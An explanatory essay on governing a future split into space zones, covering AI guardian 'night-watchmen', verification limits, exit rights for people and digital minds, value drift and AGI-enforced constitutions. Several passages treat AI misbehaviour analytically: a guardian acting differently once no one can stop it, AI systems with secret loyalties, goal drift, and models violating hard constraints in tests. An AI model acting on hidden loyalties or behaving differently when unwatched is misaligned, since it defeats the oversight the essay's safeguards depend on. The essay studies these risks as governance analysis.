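| Average share of zones with a flawed watchman | 1% | 1% |

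Ten designs are better than one if the flaw might turn watchmen into tyrants, because some zones would almost certainly stay free. But if the flaw might let someone trigger vacuum decay, a single design is better, because one failure could destroy everything within reach. Forethought accepts that it cannot avoid this trade-off.

Putting three designs in every system and letting them act only by majority might do better, much like the LessWrong variant with divided functions. If each design has the same 1% risk of being flawed, the chance that at least two are flawed is only about 0.03%. But that figure holds only if the flaws are independent, and developers who use similar data and methods tend to make similar mistakes.

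A reader of Forethought's essay suggested testing institutions in stages before anyone leaves the solar system. People's resources would grow tenfold at a time, with a pause after each step to see what had gone wrong. This would probably expose many practical problems, but it would test the guardian less well, because the guardian might behave well near its makers and differently once nobody could stop it.

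### What the watchman has to see

How much surveillance the guardian needs depends on which harms it must prevent. A launch at close to the speed of light takes a great deal of energy and would be hard to hide from someone in the same star system. Forethought thinks the guardian might have to monitor every large industrial facility to prevent unauthorised launches and superweapons, but hopes it would not need to monitor individuals. Forethought would also accept looser checks on lesser duties, such as paying taxes, because a few violations would not be catastrophic.

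Suffering inside computers is much harder to detect, so the guardian would have to examine the computations. For people who live as software, that could mean reading their thoughts. A zone that valued privacy might find this worse than most of the harms the guardian was meant to prevent.

One LessWrong reader argued that an AI inspector could be less intrusive than a human one, because its operators could erase its memory of everything except its report on the forbidden weapon. Another replied that people have no reason to trust a promise to erase that memory, and that once the inspections exist, someone will be tempted to use them for other purposes. Forethought has the same worry about present governments, because technology for finding terrorists can also find dissidents.

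Forethought also suggests that the watchmen could switch themselves off once settlers had reached every star they could, ideally after the expansion of the universe had put each galaxy out of reach of catastrophes in the others. Most lives might come after that point, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But zones within one galaxy could still destroy each other, and nobody would be left to stop a cruel zone.

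### Updates that arrive at different times

An update can travel no faster than light. If a vote began at the centre of the Milky Way, the proposal would take about 50,000 years to reach the edge, the ballots would take as long to return, and the result would take as long again to go out. The new rule would apply everywhere only after about 150,000 years. Mistakes found soon after a probe leaves are easier to correct. A correction sent one year after launch will reach the colony less than a year after the probe does, probably before anyone there has built much.

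Conflicting updates would be harder to handle. Suppose two places 1,000 light years apart both claim to be the legitimate authority after a disputed vote, and send out contradictory rules. Watchmen near one of them might apply its rules for almost 1,000 years before they heard of the other's. Each group might then treat probes carrying the other version as unauthorised and destroy them. The makers could have each update take effect only after all the watchmen had received it, but a warning about a new weapon could not wait that long. Eventually the most distant settlements would receive no more updates.

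Forethought expects few urgent updates, because science will probably have identified most of the dangers before large-scale expansion begins. This is one reason to keep the code hard to change. Another is that anyone who captured an easy update process would control the strongest force in every zone. But if the code were too hard to change, a bad rule could last forever.

### Who writes the code

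Even a short code needs interpretation. One LessWrong reader asked whether the watchman would intervene if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, or if a persecuted minority tried to secede. The proposal's author thinks China might consent to the treaty only if it permits an invasion of Taiwan. The author suggests that cases the treaty does not cover could be decided by a panel of people, by a simulation of such a panel, or by whatever the world powers would agree to in a fair bargain weighted by their strength.

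*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises a similar feature of the AI Futures Project's plan, under which a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, would decide which ways of training AI are too unsafe. The essay objects that such a rule only gives the strong better information for using force, whereas a constitution should limit what they can demand. If the guardian's code follows the balance of power, the guardian may forbid the way of life of a weak zone with unusual values, even though it was supposed to protect that zone.

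The supplement to *AI 2040* says that defining even "torture" and "slavery" may take considerable reflection by advanced AI. In the online discussion of the scenario, a reader asked why delegates would not use an AI capable of this to answer their other moral questions before dividing the cosmos. One of the scenario's writers agreed that this was basically the right approach, but said that making AI systems good at philosophy might be very difficult and might not happen by default.

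### Bargaining when war is forbidden

Countries negotiate today knowing that war is the last resort. A LessWrong reader pointed out that a guardian would remove this fallback, and that much would then depend on what replaced it. Suppose zones A and B are dividing newly reachable resources worth 100. If they fought for all of it, A would have a 70% chance of winning and each side would lose 10 by fighting, so A can expect 60 from war and B can expect 20. The Nash bargaining solution gives each side its fallback plus half of what remains, which makes the split 70 to 30. If the guardian forbids war and neither side gets anything without an agreement, both fallbacks are zero and the split becomes 50 to 50.

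A would therefore lose 20 by accepting the watchman, and even the equal split is worse for A than war, so A would probably refuse to sign unless the treaty guaranteed it more. On Earth, existing property can serve as the fallback, but nobody owns the stars yet. The powers might have to settle the largest question, who gets what in space, before they could create the watchman, even though it was partly meant to let them postpone such questions. Once they had signed, the watchman could enforce the terms even as B grew stronger, which would remove A's reason for a preventive war.

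If war were forbidden, other kinds of pressure would matter more. The LessWrong author wants the watchman to prevent extortion too, such as a threat to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. One reader replied that most negotiation uses leverage, and that few governments would give it up. Another doubted that the watchman would add much, because countries could already bind themselves more tightly than they do, and powerful ones have rarely deferred to impartial judges. This reader thought that an enforcer that did not exploit its power might be a bigger advance, which makes the watchman's reliability the main issue.

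### What engineers can prove

Forethought supports the plan but says it would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the watchman would enforce only the narrow code. It expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems with provably limited powers.

The strongest guarantee for software is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every permitted input. AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that people can trust a proof even if an unreliable AI wrote it, because a small, verified program checks the proof and rejects it if it is invalid. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

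In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the same approach to widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). They cover 239 entry points, where test programs feed data into the libraries (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). A typical program has 18,000 machine instructions and a proof of 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction, according to the Russian-language site OpenNET (2026).

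| | The 123 libraries | A night-watchman |
|---|---|---|
| Property to prove | The program ends without a crash, memory error or failed internal check | The watchman stops every forbidden act and uses its power for nothing else |
| Object of the proof | Compiled code of known structure | A superintelligence, and any improved version it builds |
| Situations covered | Any input under 64 MB | Anything that happens in a star system, including attempts to deceive it |
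| Assumed surroundings | A model of one type of processor running Linux | Real machinery that must last for billions of years |

Longer proofs would not close this gap. Fermat's Last Theorem and the absence of a crash can be stated exactly, but nobody has an exact definition of astronomical suffering. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a claim, but not that the claim captures what people meant. Today's leading AI systems also learn their behaviour from data, so they contain no written rules to verify. *AI 2040*'s best case, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, is a new and more mathematical kind of AI that people could prove trustworthy, or at least willing to accept correction. A verified guardian would probably need such a breakthrough.

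Engineers could verify some of the machinery around the guardian much sooner. They might prove that its software accepts only properly signed updates, that an inspector's memory is erased after each report, or that a launch system will not fire unless a copy of the guardian is on board. They would still have to show that no one could build a second launch system in secret, which is a question about the physical world. A guardian that controlled only launches would come closest to meeting Forethought's condition. It could prevent races and the theft of unclaimed stars, but it would leave zones free to torture their inhabitants or run experiments that might destroy everyone.

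## The right to leave for dissenters, children and newly created minds

People in a badly run zone would be much safer if they could leave. Most schemes for a divided world therefore rely on an exit right, an enforceable right to leave a zone and settle somewhere that has to take the leaver in. One purpose of the right is to make staying count as consent, so that a zone can have strict rules without forcing them on anyone. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) describes an extreme version of this idea from the philosopher Michael Otsuka, who imagines a vast archipelago with more habitable islands than anyone needs and cheap travel between them. Anyone who stayed on an oppressive island would have chosen to, so respecting people's choices would mean accepting even that society as legitimate. Otsuka does not use the argument to defend any existing regime.

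Exit is also supposed to discipline rulers. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a failing organisation can leave (exit) or press for change (voice). Thierer's *Voice, Exit, and Innovation* quotes Hirschman's view that complaints work better when people could leave if ignored. But Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. When the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, the public schools lose their most effective critics.

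Carson (2025), in *Exit and Voice*, objects to schemes such as Yarvin's Patchwork, in which residents can leave but never vote. Workplaces, utilities and shared housing each need a single policy, so people with no say in it can only choose which owner to obey. This also weakens the argument from consent, because someone who moves from one autocratic zone to another may just be picking the least bad option.

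### What a leaver needs

A right to exit requires more than a law that allows people to leave. *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* proposes a solution to each of the main obstacles to leaving, but all the solutions depend on UniGov, the authority above the communities.

| What a leaver needs | What can go wrong | Alexander's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of alternatives | The zone controls schools and news | Every child takes a class about the other communities |
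| Permission to go | The zone punishes leavers or their families | UniGov destroys any community that coerces people to stay |
| Means to travel | Leavers own nothing or live too far away | Embassies hand out free tickets |
| A place that must accept them | Every other zone refuses | The capital admits anyone |
| An enforcer | Nobody can overrule the zone | UniGov commands a joint military |

International law is weakest on admission to a new country. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) says that everyone may leave any country, but it doesn't oblige any other country to let them settle. In 1938, when the German government was still pushing Jews to emigrate, 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss the refugees, and nearly all declined to take many more.

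People who leave may need help even after another society lets them in. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* (Ben-Porath, 2010) describes the "lost boys" of an American polygamous sect. Some of these young men left by choice, and the sect's leader sent others away because polygamy required fewer men than women. Many struggled with unemployment and drugs, which may have discouraged other boys from leaving. Ben-Porath therefore recommends "entrance paths", such as help finding work and joining civic life, similar to what some immigrants receive. This help doesn't interfere with the group that people are leaving, but the receiving society has to pay for it.

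The distances that protect zones in space from conquest would also make them hard to leave. At a tenth of the speed of light, a trip to a star four light years away would take 40 years, and people could hardly move between zones in different galaxies.

### Is permission to leave enough?

Kukathas, who proposed the liberal archipelago, thinks the right to leave is the only fundamental right an individual has against a community. Norton (2003), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, summarises his view as giving groups no special privileges but allowing them to run themselves illiberally. According to Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, Kukathas would tolerate forced marriage, cruel punishments and parents who leave their children illiterate or refuse them standard medical treatment, as long as members can leave without being killed. The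 only other condition is that a wider society exists and is open to them. Kukathas argues that many people don't value personal autonomy, and that no single moral standard entitles a state to reform the groups they belong to.

On this view, having a lot to lose by leaving does not make people less free. Someone whose employer doubles their pay has more to lose by resigning, but is as free to resign as before. Econlib (2010) applies similar reasoning to Amish women, who live in a poor and strongly patriarchal community that few people leave. It argues that they are just as free as other American women because the law lets them leave, but that using threats of violence to keep them would be a terrible crime.

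The political theorist Susan Moller Okin replied that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many patriarchal groups, girls receive less schooling than boys, marry young and grow up expecting to obey. A woman who leaves may also lose her property, her children and all contact with her family. Shachar (2000), in *The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies*, adds that women can suffer under a group's family law and still value belonging to the group. If they can only submit or leave, they must either keep suffering under that law or give up belonging to the group.

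Upbringing can also make leaving almost unthinkable. *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (Fagan, 2006) cites Sawitri Saharso's research on Hindustani women in the Netherlands. They had the same legal right to divorce as other Dutch women, but many had learned that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally and that marriage made her a mature woman. If an abused wife left, taking her back would disgrace her own family. Kukathas replies that people are free if they can act on their preferences, however they acquired those preferences.

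Okin and Fagan are right that permission to leave is not enough, but outsiders will find it hard to tell which women are trapped and which sincerely accept their way of life. Okin would have the state enforce individual rights against the groups these women belong to. She would normally make an exception only for groups that have themselves been oppressed, and only if their women, consulted without intimidation, gave good reasons for keeping a practice. Zucker objects that this treats women as victims unless they can satisfy liberal judges.

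The political philosopher Brian Barry offered a more practical test by dividing the losses that come with leaving into three kinds. Some are part of leaving itself, as when someone who leaves a church loses its sacraments. Others result from people using their own freedom, as when former friends stop visiting. The third kind are losses that nobody is entitled to impose, such as the loss of a livelihood, and Barry thought the state should act only against these.

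A Hutterite colony in Manitoba, which held all its property in common, expelled several men who had joined another church. The men asked for a share of the assets, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that they were owed nothing. The dissenting judge, Louis-Philippe Pigeon, thought that losing any claim to the assets made it practically impossible for members to change their religion. A zone could be required to give people who leave a share of what they helped build and still keep its other rules, though a wave of departures might then force a small commune to sell its land.

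Some people could be protected without leaving. Shachar describes an Israeli case in which a Muslim girl born outside marriage had no legal father under religious law, and a civil court said it could not decide the matter. The Supreme Court left her religious status to the religious court but let a civil court order her biological father to support her. Zucker proposes a "gradational" exit right that would let people withdraw from one practice and remain in the community. Both approaches help people who want to stay, but they give an outside authority power inside the zone.

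### Children

Small children cannot use an exit right, and their upbringing affects whether they will ever want to. The best-known legal case is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16, but Amish parents stopped sending theirs after the eighth grade, at about 14. They feared that high school would draw the children away from the faith. A scholar of the Amish testified that compulsory high school could eventually destroy the community.

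The US Supreme Court sided with the parents. It thought one or two more years of school would add little to the practical training Amish teenagers already received, and saw no evidence that people who left the community became a burden on society. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because only one of the three children had testified about what she wanted. A child who hoped to become a pianist or an astronaut would have to break with the Amish way of life, and leaving school at 14 would make that much harder. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that adults should preserve choices that children are not yet old enough to make.

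How much this right threatens a community depends partly on its birth rate. If each couple raises six children, the community can keep its size even if two-thirds of them leave, but with two children per couple it shrinks whenever more people leave than join. The Amish have large families. *Consenting Adults?* (Mazie 2005) describes their practice of rumspringa, a period of a year or more, starting at 16, when young people may break church rules before deciding whether to join the church. Most estimates put the share who join above 80%. Their decision to join is better evidence of consent than residence alone, but they make it with only eight years of schooling, and Econlib notes that parents watch the girls closely.

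Researchers disagree about what outsiders should add to the right to leave. *The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* recommends schooling that leaves students reasonably able to go if membership becomes too painful, without requiring them to choose all their beliefs rationally. Ben-Porath would focus on helping adults, arguing that using schools to make children autonomous interferes with families and can undermine a culture. Focusing on adults is easier on communities but makes leaving harder, since an adult who never learned to read needs far more help than a child.

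More forceful intervention can go badly. In 2008 Texas authorities removed 439 children and young women from the polygamous sect's ranch after allegations of abuse and forced under-age marriage. Some of the women did not want to leave. Within about two months, the state's courts had ruled that the authorities lacked grounds for the mass removal, and nearly all the children had gone back.

UniGov's compulsory class would give every child a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world" and directions to the nearest official who can arrange an exit. This deals with ignorance better than a right that children must discover for themselves. But somebody has to decide what counts as brainwashing, and Alexander sets no minimum age for leaving. If a ten-year-old asks to go after a quarrel with their parents, a temporary stay elsewhere might be a sensible first step.

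### Minds made to order

Many of a future zone's inhabitants might be digital minds, which run on computers and have designers. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that designers could give such minds easily satisfied preferences, and that the minds could be copied much faster than humans have children.

A zone could respect everyone's right to leave and still lose nobody if it created only minds that wanted to stay. *The Archipelago* warns that persuasion and desire already complicate the idea of consent. The problem is harder for a designed mind, because its maker may have chosen the desire behind its consent.

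Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in 2020 that an AI system with the moral status of a human should have self-respect and be free to explore values other than those its makers gave it. They were especially worried about systems that would cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their makers. Steve Petersen has defended making robots that want to serve, arguing that they get what they want and that nobody has overridden any earlier wishes. They disagree about whether satisfying a desire is good for someone if another person installed that desire for their own benefit. Either way, if minds designed to serve never ask to leave, that is weak evidence that their zone treats them well, and an exit right protects them much less than it protects people whose rulers did not choose their desires.

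Digital minds that want to leave would have one advantage over humans, because a zone could transmit them at the speed of light. But the zone would control the computers they run on. If a mind asked to leave, the zone could pause it, delete it, or restore an earlier copy and change whatever had led to the request. It could also let one copy go and keep another. An embassy would not help a mind that had been changed so that it no longer wanted to go there. An effective right to leave would need to include a channel to outsiders that the zone could not block, a ban on altering anyone who had used it, and freedom for every copy that wanted to leave.

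Guaranteeing every leaver passage and enough resources to start again creates a different problem if minds can copy themselves. If a mind and all its copies each copy themselves once a year, there will be 1,024 minds after ten years and more than a million after 20. After ten years, a grant fund that grows by 3% a year could give each mind only about 1/760 of what it could have given the original. Settling new territory would not solve this, because even if settlers spread in all directions at a constant speed, the volume they reach would grow only with the cube of time, and repeated doubling eventually outpaces that.

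Several rules could limit the damage.

| Rule | What it does well | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on how many minds each zone may create | Keeps the total number of claims predictable | Restricts zones that would treat new minds well |
| One grant for each original, shared among its copies | Prevents anyone from copying themselves to get more | Later copies may receive too little to leave |
| An endowment from the creator for each new mind | Makes those who create minds pay for their freedom | Zones may hide minds or design them never to leave |
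| Inspection by outsiders | Can find hidden minds and blocked requests | Inspectors may have to read private thoughts |

The endowment seems the fairest starting point, because whoever decided to create the mind pays for its independence. Suppose running a mind costs 1 a year and its creator must set aside 50, enough for 50 years of independence. A zone that gains 2 a year from the mind's work would need 25 years to recover the endowment, so it would have much less reason to create workers by the million. The money should belong to the mind whether or not it leaves. If unused endowments went back to the creator, the zone would profit from designing minds that never asked to go. The rule would still need inspectors, because an endowment wouldn't help a mind that outsiders didn't know about.

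### What open exits do to peace

Letting a zone's unhappiest members leave can relieve conflict inside it. The Peace of Augsburg used exit this way, allowing religious dissenters to emigrate. But losing many people can weaken a zone and bring it into conflict with its neighbours.

About 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and the summer of 1961, out of a population of roughly 18 million. Around half were under 25, and many were doctors, engineers or skilled workers. East Germans could hear about life in the West on the radio and travel there through Berlin, and West Germany treated them as its own citizens. Their departure removed many of the government's opponents but also deprived the economy of workers it badly needed. In August 1961 the government closed the border in Berlin and began to build the Wall, where at least 140 people died.

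The open border had also threatened peace between the two blocs. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had repeatedly demanded that Western troops leave Berlin, partly because of the exodus. President John F. Kennedy reportedly said privately that a wall was a lot better than a war. American and Soviet tanks confronted each other in the city that October, but the crisis then eased. Closing the border probably made war less likely, but it harmed the people trapped behind the Wall.

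Hirschman returned to the case of East Germany in 1993. He argued that exit had weakened opposition there for decades because potential critics left or the government expelled them. But in 1989, after Hungary opened its border with Austria, thousands of East Germans escaped that way, and their flight encouraged those who stayed behind to protest. The Wall fell within months. Exit can therefore weaken an opposition slowly or help bring down a government suddenly, so a zone's rulers have reason to fear it even when few people are leaving.

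Zones can also dispute who is entitled to those who leave. Before the American Civil War, people escaped from slavery to the northern states, and a federal law of 1850 required officials there to help return them. Several northern states obstructed the law, and South Carolina listed this among its reasons for leaving the Union in 1860. The two sides disagreed about whether the people escaping had rights or were someone's property. Zones could have the same dispute about created minds if the makers of those minds regarded them as equipment.

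A zone could also use leavers against its neighbours. West Germany paid more than three billion marks to free about 33,000 East German political prisoners. The payments did a great deal of good, but they also gave the East German government an income from imprisoning people. A future zone might create miserable minds in order to sell their freedom, or send billions of copies to a neighbour that was bound to accept them. Rules on admission would therefore need to be accompanied by limits on creating minds.

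### Enforcing exit without a guardian

Within a country, the state can protect people who want to leave a group. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) observes that people hold their right to leave a group as citizens of the larger state around it. Independent zones would have no larger state above them to protect that right.

Other zones could still offer some help. A zone that needs workers might admit people, and two zones whose dissenters sympathise with each other might agree to exchange them. Governments can also attach conditions to trade. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, an American law passed at the end of 1974, denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, after the Soviet government rejected the conditions, then rose to about 51,000 in 1979. Emigration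 seems to have followed relations between the superpowers more than the law.

A guardian would make exit more reliable, but it would also give people a powerful new authority to fear. A contributor to an exchange published by Liberty Fund (2016) doubts that any arrangement can fully protect people from both local despots and distant bureaucrats. To protect adults' right to leave, the guardian would need little more than embassies, transport and one place that admitted everybody. Nearby zones might provide these by treaty, without a guardian, if at least one of them was willing to take the people no other zone wanted.

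Protecting children would require access to schools and homes, and protecting created minds would require access to every computer large enough to run one. Enforcers would also need the power to stop a zone from pausing or changing a mind before the mind could ask for help. Few zones would grant their neighbours that access by treaty, for the same reasons they resist arms inspections. If a zone were determined to keep created minds, probably only an enforcer already inside it could stop it.

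## Value drift inside a zone and constitutions enforced by AI

A zone's neighbours make plans based on its values. They may leave a border thinly defended because the people across it have no interest in growth, invest in a joint project because an earlier government signed an agreement to take part, or tolerate a laboratory because its owners have always refused to run dangerous experiments. If the zone's values change, these arrangements can all fail without any attack.

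A slow change in a zone's values can have large and sudden effects. A community that lives on one planet uses at most the sunlight that falls there. According to *How to make the future better*, seizing unowned resources in the solar system could multiply a country's energy about a billionfold, enough to dominate its rivals without military action. A zone that has its own star but chooses to live quietly on one planet could expand in the same way, and only its values keep it from doing so.

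### Five kinds of change

Value drift is a gradual change in a group's aims that its founders did not choose. For example, a commune might keep its rule of common ownership but allow one exception after another until private wealth is normal. Drift differs from reflection, in which people examine their values and revise them for reasons they accept. A zone's members may welcome reflection and fear drift, but the distinction matters less to neighbouring zones, because even a sincere moral discovery can end a treaty.

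A population's values can also shift without anyone changing their mind. If 2% of people die each year and newcomers replace them, about half the original population is gone after 35 years. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill cites Max Planck's view that science usually advances because older generations die off, and suggests that moral progress may depend on the same process.

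Selection among subgroups can work almost as quickly. If 1% of a zone's people belong to a sect that doubles every 20 years, and the rest of the population stays constant, the sect becomes the majority after about 133 years. Hanson's essay *Our Big Oops* predicts that insular, fertile groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews) would dominate the world within a few centuries if they kept growing at this rate. That would require their children to keep staying in the group, which is far from certain.

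Finally, a faction can seize control while most people's values stay the same. *Here Are The Pathways* describes one way this could happen, through AI systems with secret loyalties, which are hidden objectives that favour a particular person or group.

Hanson thinks competition used to limit drift. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and when one adopted habits that left it unable to cope with war, famine or disease, its neighbours soon replaced it. Today a single elite culture sets norms almost everywhere and cultures rarely die, so bad norms can accumulate. Splitting the world into many insular groups with deep differences might help, though Hanson expects this to be hard to enforce and to harm innovation. Zones with secure borders would provide variety but little selection, because no neighbour could replace a zone that had adopted bad norms.

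Millidge, who analysed the war between galaxies, is more hopeful about competition. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) argues that affection, curiosity and anger at cheats evolved because they helped those who had them compete, mostly by making cooperation possible, and that freedom from competition mainly produces random drift. Competition favours cooperative values only under conditions such as roughly equal power, repeated dealings, good memories and gains from trade. Neighbouring stars are more likely to meet these conditions than distant galaxies. One reader objected that AI systems could develop trust and reputation among themselves without extending either to humans, much as corporations honour contracts without being worth caring about for their own sake.

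### How long constitutions last

National constitutions offer the best statistics on founders' attempts to bind their successors. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton traced 792 of them between 1789 and 2006. The mean lifespan was 17 years. About 7% lasted less than two years, half had ended by year 18, and only 19% reached year 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median lifespan of 19 years. The risk of replacement peaks at around years 10 and 35. It seems to ease near year 50 but never disappears. Sweden, for example, replaced its constitution in 1974 after 165 years.

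Losing half of all constitutions in 18 years implies an average risk of almost 4% a year. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a constitution would need an annual risk about 55,000 times lower.

These figures measure how long documents survive, which is only loosely related to how long their aims survive. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found that a replacement still resembled its predecessor, with a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.98 for a constitution before and after amendment. A constitution can also outlast its original aims. Chile's 1980 constitution, which General Augusto Pinochet commissioned to make authoritarian rule permanent, survived the return to democracy with substantial amendments.

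Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements of constitutions to leaders who want more power than the constitution allows. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from standing again in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. Constitutions lasted longer when they had more legitimacy at the outset and when they were easier to amend, because an ambitious leader could then change the rules without discarding the constitution. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports a similar conclusion from Ginsburg and Melton, who said the Norwegian constitution had lasted 200 years because it is easy to change. Only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted had lasted 100 years.

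Bolivia's constitution of 1828 shows the danger of rigidity. It forbade any amendment for ten years, and the country replaced it in 1831.

### The argument for permanence

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make institutions last vastly longer than this. Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, describes lock-in as the point when the values that control actions stop changing. Finnveden and colleagues define it more broadly, as a moment after which it is much less uncertain how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. By their definition, a locked-in society can still change within a narrow range, such as an endless cycle of booms and crashes.

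MacAskill sets out their argument as a series of steps.

1. The founders write a constitution, which can be very complex, and train an AGI to understand it and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. They store copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) in many places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
3. They give the AGI the means of enforcement. It might run the government itself. Alternatively, every police and military machine might obey the constitution, refer unclear cases to the AGI and stop anyone from building machines that do not.
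4. As the working systems learn and change, the institution reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same aims. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.
5. The institution stays strong enough to survive revolts, disasters and attacks.

MacAskill adds several reasons to expect less disruption in future. Rulers might live forever or design successors who share their values. New inventions would stop upsetting the existing order once a civilisation had discovered nearly everything useful. Outsiders would no longer be a threat if one power dominated the world, or if defence were so strong that conquest was impossible.

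A regime would not need all of this from the start. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Its success depends on how fast the risk of failure falls from one stage to the next. If each stage has a 10% chance of failing, the regime has only a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which cover about 10,000 years. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at every stage, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

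### Copies, new cases and outsiders

Digital storage is the strongest part of the argument. Suppose the record contains a billion bits, and each copy of each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. Machines compare the copies annually and restore each bit to the majority value. With three copies, the first permanent error would appear after about 330 years on average. With five it would take 100 million years, and with seven nearly 30 trillion.

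As with the night-watchmen, this does not protect against a flaw that all the copies share. Step four compares later systems with the original AGI, so it would not find a flaw in the original. If someone had given the original AGI a secret loyalty, the check would preserve that loyalty too. *Here Are The Pathways* recommends audits for secret loyalties and protection against tampering with training data. Both would have to work before the founders made any copies.

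New cases are harder to handle than copying errors. Suppose a constitution gives every person one vote, and centuries later a digital citizen makes a thousand copies of herself. The text does not settle whether she now has a thousand votes. A longer text would not solve the problem, since India's constitution has about 115,000 words and its courts still have to interpret it. An AGI trained to understand the founders' purposes might do much better than a text alone. But the original system has information only about the world at its founding, so someone must explain the new case to it, and a slanted explanation could change the answer. It might also keep applying the founders' original views where the founders would have changed their minds.

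Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, object to the last step. They point out that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power, which has never existed. Elections, separated powers and individual rights work against one emerging. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that groups able to use ordinary contracts and laws would want a bargain as permanent as AI could make it.

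The objection works well against lock-in of the whole world but is weaker against lock-in of a single zone. If defence is strong enough, a zone can control its own territory indefinitely without dominating anyone else, and MacAskill notes that individual countries could adopt the scheme at home. Some groups would also have a strong reason to want permanence, since it could let them make lasting promises. In the earlier example of preventive war, the declining zone attacked because its rival could not make such a promise.

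Persuasion and size would still be dangers, as they are in a war between galaxies. Millidge says that a mind spread around a star would need minutes for each thought, and one spread across neighbouring stars would need years. A ruler would therefore have to send out successors that think for themselves, and its realm could grow only as far as it could trust them to keep its aims. Some might put their own reproduction first, which Millidge calls "mind cancer". Each colony would need its own copy of the original for the check in step four, and a way to stop the colonists from altering it.

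### How closely models follow written principles

Today's language models provide some evidence on whether AI systems would keep to a constitution. OpenAI trains its models to follow a document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models.

*BMMS* (2026) tested whether models under pressure follow the rules that these documents treat as hard constraints. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, violated 41.5% of the hard constraints in the company's own Model Spec, and a newer OpenAI model violated 31.7%. Two models from other developers violated only 22.0% and 23.2%. Compliance therefore seems to depend on much more than whether a model's developer wrote the rules. Every model, including those from developers that wrote neither document, scored higher on Anthropic's constitution than on the Model Spec, so the constitution is probably easier to follow.

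*SpecEval* (2025) compared companies by having each company's model judge whether that company's models followed its published guidelines. The most and least reliable companies differed by nearly 20%. The method resembles the proposed check by an original AGI and has a similar weakness. A model that misreads a rule when it acts may misread it in the same way when it judges. But averaging the verdicts of three companies' models gave similar scores, which suggests that self-judgement did not distort the results much.

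A model has more opportunities to drift from its goal during a long task. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave AI agents a goal and then exposed them to pressure from competing goals. Every model they tested drifted to some extent. In the hardest setting, the best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words.

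Newer models would probably do better on all three tests, but a permanent constitution would require far greater reliability. An AGI that made one important decision a day for a million years would make 365 million of them. To have an even chance of never violating the constitution, its risk of a violation would have to be about one in 500 million per decision. A few violations might be harmless if systems without the same flaw caught them.

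### Predictable neighbours and preserved mistakes

A zone that cannot change has advantages for its neighbours. If its constitution permanently forbids expansion and its neighbours can verify this, they have much less to fear when it grows stronger.

But the period before the constitution takes effect could be dangerous. Neighbours who dislike its terms might attack because they see their last chance to block them. The conflict over the terms inside the zone might be just as fierce. Goldstein and Salib note that the losers of an election accept the result partly because they expect to have a chance of winning later. A permanent constitution would remove that reason, because the losers of the founding vote could never reverse it.

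Permanent rules can also preserve something terrible. In March 1861 the US Congress tried to keep slave states in the Union by proposing a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. The American Civil War began in April, and too few states ever ratified the proposal. If it had been ratified and had prevented the war, and an incorruptible machine had enforced it, the country would have had peace but also permanent slavery.

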